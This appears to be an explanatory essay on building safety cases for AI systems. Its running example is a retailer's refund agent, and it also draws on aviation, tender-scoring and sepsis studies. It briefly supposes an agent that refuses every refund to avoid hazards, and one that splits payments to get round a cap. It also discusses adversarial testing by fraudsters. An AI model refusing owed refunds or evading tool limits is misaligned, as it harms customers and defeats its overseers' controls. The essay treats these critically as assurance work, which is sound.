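Completeness and ratification together serve much the same purpose as Intent, which in aviation means that the recorded behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) works out how to argue Intent for a system that learned its behaviour from data. The FAA sponsored the study and published it in July 2026, but it is not FAA policy.

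The hypothetical system keeps an aircraft pointed along the centre of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras feed three neural networks, each of which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A flight management system combines the estimates and steers. Because a failure could be catastrophic, Paul and colleagues assume the most demanding assurance level.

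In ordinary software, engineers can compare the detailed requirements with the high-level ones. A neural network has no such detailed text, and Paul and colleagues treat the algorithm that it learned from its training data as the counterpart. Their Intent argument therefore needs premises about data as well as about requirements:

- The requirements are correct, complete and verifiable.
- The training data suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples.
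- The network does not operate outside the scope of what the stakeholders want.

An input filter helps keep the system within its scope by blocking images that differ too much from the training data. Customers, safety engineers, AI engineers, regulators and others have to agree on the foreseeable operating conditions, each at the level of detail their work needs.

The study's tests, which used images from a flight simulator, show why this agreement matters. A network trained only on morning images had an average squared error of 2.3 in the morning and 103.4 at night. One trained on all conditions had errors between 2.7 and 3.7 by day but 15.7 at night. Someone arguing Intent for that second network would have to show that the night-time error is acceptable or exclude night landings.

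A real argument would also need more than the study provides. All the images came from one simulated runway and a camera on the right wing, but the proposed aircraft also has cameras on its nose and left wing. The study's sample requirements don't specify how accurate the estimated angle must be. The study contributes a structure for the argument, which covers only neural networks trained on labelled examples.

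The retailer can adopt the premises about requirements and scope. It can't argue much about training data, because it rents a language model whose data it has never seen, so it has to rely more on tests of the finished agent and on limits around the model.

### What 3,000 clean runs show

To test conformance, the retailer draws 3,000 requests at random from those that arrived after the 1,000 logged runs. A simulated customer puts each request to the agent in a test environment, and a program written by a different team checks every tool call against the rules. Nobody has used these requests to infer a rule or improve the prompt. Paul and colleagues require a similar separation between development data and qualification data, because developers who know the test cases may produce a model that does well only on them.

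If the checker finds no violations in 3,000 runs, the agent breaks a rule in at most about 0.1% of requests, with 95% confidence. This bound comes from the approximation 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs without a violation.

If the true violation rate were 0.1% or higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. This is what 95% confidence means here. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% probability of being safe. At 100,000 requests a year, a violation rate of 0.1% would still produce about 100 violations.

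A single violation would raise the bound to about 0.16%. If the engineers then fixed the fault, they couldn't just rerun that request and report 3,000 clean runs, because the repaired agent is a different agent and needs a new set of requests.

The bound covers all requests together, so it can hide a higher failure rate on one type of request. If 8% of requests exceed $200, only about 240 of the 3,000 runs test the escalation rule. If none of those 240 fail, the upper bound on the failure rate for large refunds is about 1.2%. To reach 0.1% for this rule alone, the retailer would have to test 3,000 large requests.

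The calculation also depends on four assumptions:

- The runs are independent. If engineers wrote 100 requests and had a language model reword each one 30 times, the agent might treat all 30 versions alike. In the worst case that amounts to 100 tests, with a bound of about 3%.
- Future requests resemble the tested ones. They may not at Christmas, and fraudsters choose their requests deliberately. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, someone who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.
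- The checker notices violations. If it misses one in five, the bound rises to about 0.125%.
- The agent stays the same.

Even if all four hold, the argument shouldn't rest on the 3,000 runs alone. Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for advanced AI models in which a developer in effect calls a model safe because tests at deployment found no problem. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which people trust because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as one step among many. At the retailer, the equivalent decisions include the ratified rules and the limits on what the agent's tools can do.

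### Why a model update ends the claim

The bound holds only for the version of the agent that produced the 3,000 runs. It stops applying as soon as the language model changes, even if the provider calls the update minor.

The retailer may not be told about the update. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn that a model's owner can change it without notice, and that the company using it doesn't control such changes. They recommend updating the safety case along with the system and defining what should trigger retesting the system.

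The three claims make it easier to see what the retailer has to redo. Ratification still holds, because the managers' decisions about refunds don't depend on the model. Completeness probably still holds too, unless the new model does something nobody had thought to regulate. Conformance has to be tested again for the new model. The retailer can stay on the old model if the provider allows it, or send refunds to humans until the new test is finished.

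For updates, Lee and colleagues suggest showing that the new version is not statistically significantly worse than the old one. This is weak evidence if the test is small. With 100 runs of each version, a rise from no violations to two would not be statistically significant, but a true rate of 2% would mean about 2,000 violations a year.

### Starting from what must never happen

If the managers still disagree about the rules, the retailer can make a narrower argument based on hazards. Feakins and colleagues describe the usual steps in safety engineering. People identify what could cause harm, eliminate the hazards they can, and make the others less likely or less severe. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. People record this work in a hazard log throughout the system's life.

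Habli and colleagues describe a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. To reduce this risk, the detection service has to locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite captures. Engineers could derive these requirements from the harm that a late or missing alert would do, without logs of the network's past behaviour.

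The retailer could do the same for payments to impostors, double refunds and large payments that no human sees. It would not need to choose between 30 and 45 days, because a refund on day 40 harms nobody badly. It could then claim only that the agent is unlikely to do any of these three things.

The obvious weakness is that the list may omit a hazard. Habli and colleagues attach a separate confidence argument to the list, explaining how people generated, reviewed and updated it. For the refund agent, a fraud specialist, a chat employee and an account owner would probably think of different hazards. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that anyone has found every real-world failure of a system. As a safeguard outside the neural networks, their flight management system announces a failure when all three sets of estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This can't catch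 a mistake that the three networks share. The retailer's equivalent could be a switch that stops all payments when the hourly total reaches three times its normal level, whatever the cause.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a hazard. Feakins and colleagues ask when a badly specified goal becomes a hazardous event, and who decides. If the retailer counts only fraud and overpayment as hazards, an agent that refuses every refund would pass because it causes neither. Honest customers would be denied refunds they are owed, so a hazard-based argument needs to count wrongful refusals as hazards or be paired with a separate argument that the agent is useful.

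### No worse than the existing process

When nobody knows the right answers, a comparison can help. Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for arguing that an AI system is at least as safe as an accepted alternative. The evidence comes from substitutes for correctness, such as how consistently the system answers reworded requests, how well it does on related tasks, and how well it withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail.

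Their case study concerns a government that evaluates tenders, which are suppliers' bids for public contracts. Two people used to score each bid independently. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of them, working from the bid and the scoring criteria. No bid has a definitively correct score, so the team compared how often the reviewers were inconsistent with each other on 200 synthetic cases:

| Reviewers | Inconsistency |
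|---|---|
| Two people | 3.0% |
| One person and the AI system | 2.8% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the new process, with continued monitoring. The result is encouraging, but it measures agreement. Two reviewers who both overrate long, polished bids will agree with each other and both be wrong. The difference of 0.2 percentage points also corresponds to less than one case in 200. The team had set a limit of 5% in advance, but an inconsistency of 4.9% would have met that limit while being much worse than the human pair's 3.0%. To support "no worse than", the limit has to apply to the difference between the two processes:

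R(new) − R(old) ≤ δ

Here R is the rate of some error and δ is the largest increase that people will accept. They should choose δ before they see the results. In another example from Habli and colleagues, an AI system for treating sepsis recommended sudden large changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. After engineers penalised such changes in training, the figure fell to 8%, which is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. People who choose δ after seeing that improvement may be tempted to set it high enough to allow 8%.

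If nobody ever assured the baseline, R(old) is unknown, and so is the limit on R(new), which is R(old) + δ. In the tender case, the government had already accepted the process with two human reviewers, and the team did not argue for it separately. That acceptance may reflect long habit more than evidence. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and found that comparative claims often did not define how well the baseline had been assured.

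Suppose the retailer's human clerks unknowingly paid 1% of refunds to impostors. An agent that did the same would be no worse, which would support replacing the clerks with the agent but would not show that this level of fraud is acceptable. The retailer could measure the clerks' error rate by contacting the account owners behind a random sample of old refunds and finding out how many went to the wrong person. Managers could then decide whether "no worse" is good enough. Comparing the second version of the agent only with the first would be a poor substitute for this baseline, since the first version never escalated anything.

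### Restricting tools and permissions

The retailer can also make some violations impossible. Lee and colleagues distinguish limits that engineers impose from outside, such as blocking a tool or a network connection, from limits that depend on the model's own behaviour, such as a trained tendency to refuse. A prompt instruction to escalate refunds above $200 is the second kind, so the retailer could add an outside limit by having the payment tool reject any amount above $200 without a human's approval code.

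With such a tool, a few lines of ordinary code enforce the escalation rule. Engineers can read those lines and test them with $200.00 and $200.01, which is much easier than running 3,000 conversations. The tool could also require proof of a completed identity check and reject any payment that would bring the total above the price of the order. These limits still apply after a model update, as long as the update doesn't change the tools.

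The limits have to match the hazard. If the cap applies to each payment, an agent could pay $900 as five refunds of $180, so the tool has to add up all payments for an order. The agent must also have no other way to pay the customer, such as a tool for issuing store credit. Even a perfect limit on payments won't stop the agent from telling a customer the wrong deadline.

Restrictions also have drawbacks. The retailer could limit the agent to preparing refunds and have a human approve each one. That would remove nearly every hazard of automatic payment, but customers would wait longer, and tired employees might approve refunds without checking them. It seems better to keep human approval for large refunds and rely on the tool's limits for small ones.

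### Doubts that a reviewer should raise

Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors already believed. A reviewer can make this less likely by asking questions that could sink the argument:

| Doubt | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the person who adopted this rule have the authority to do so? | A dated record with the person's name, responsibility and reasons |
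| Did the same behaviour supply both the rule and the evidence for it? | The provenance label, and tests on requests that nobody used to write the rules |
| Has the review of hazards missed something? | A second list by people who haven't seen the first, and reports of near misses |
| Did some of the 60 unchecked refunds have a good reason? | A review of each case with the staff who know how such requests used to work |
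| Do the tests consist mostly of easy requests? | The number of tests and a separate bound for each rule |
| Would the checker notice a violation? | Runs with deliberate violations, and a sample that people check by hand |
| Could a fraudster succeed where ordinary customers don't? | Repeated attempts by skilled testers who get paid for succeeding |
| Is the baseline any good? | An independent measurement of its errors |
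| Can the agent get around a limit? | Direct calls to every tool with forbidden amounts, including split payments |
| Is the tested agent the one that customers are using? | A version number in every log, and an alarm when it changes |
| Who bears the remaining risk? | Losses broken down by group, and the name of the person who accepted them |

It is easy to neglect who bears the risk when the averages look good. The ethical part of Habli and colleagues' argument includes a claim that no group bears risk without any benefit. Account owners who never use the chat could be such a group, because the agent saves them no time but an impostor may still use it to steal their refunds. The retailer could notify them of every refund on their account and give them a quick way to dispute it.

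If the retailer can't answer a doubt, it can narrow the claim. Without skilled testers posing as fraudsters, for example, it has evidence only about ordinary customers. It could then let the agent pay refunds to the card used for the purchase and have a human handle requests to refund any other account.
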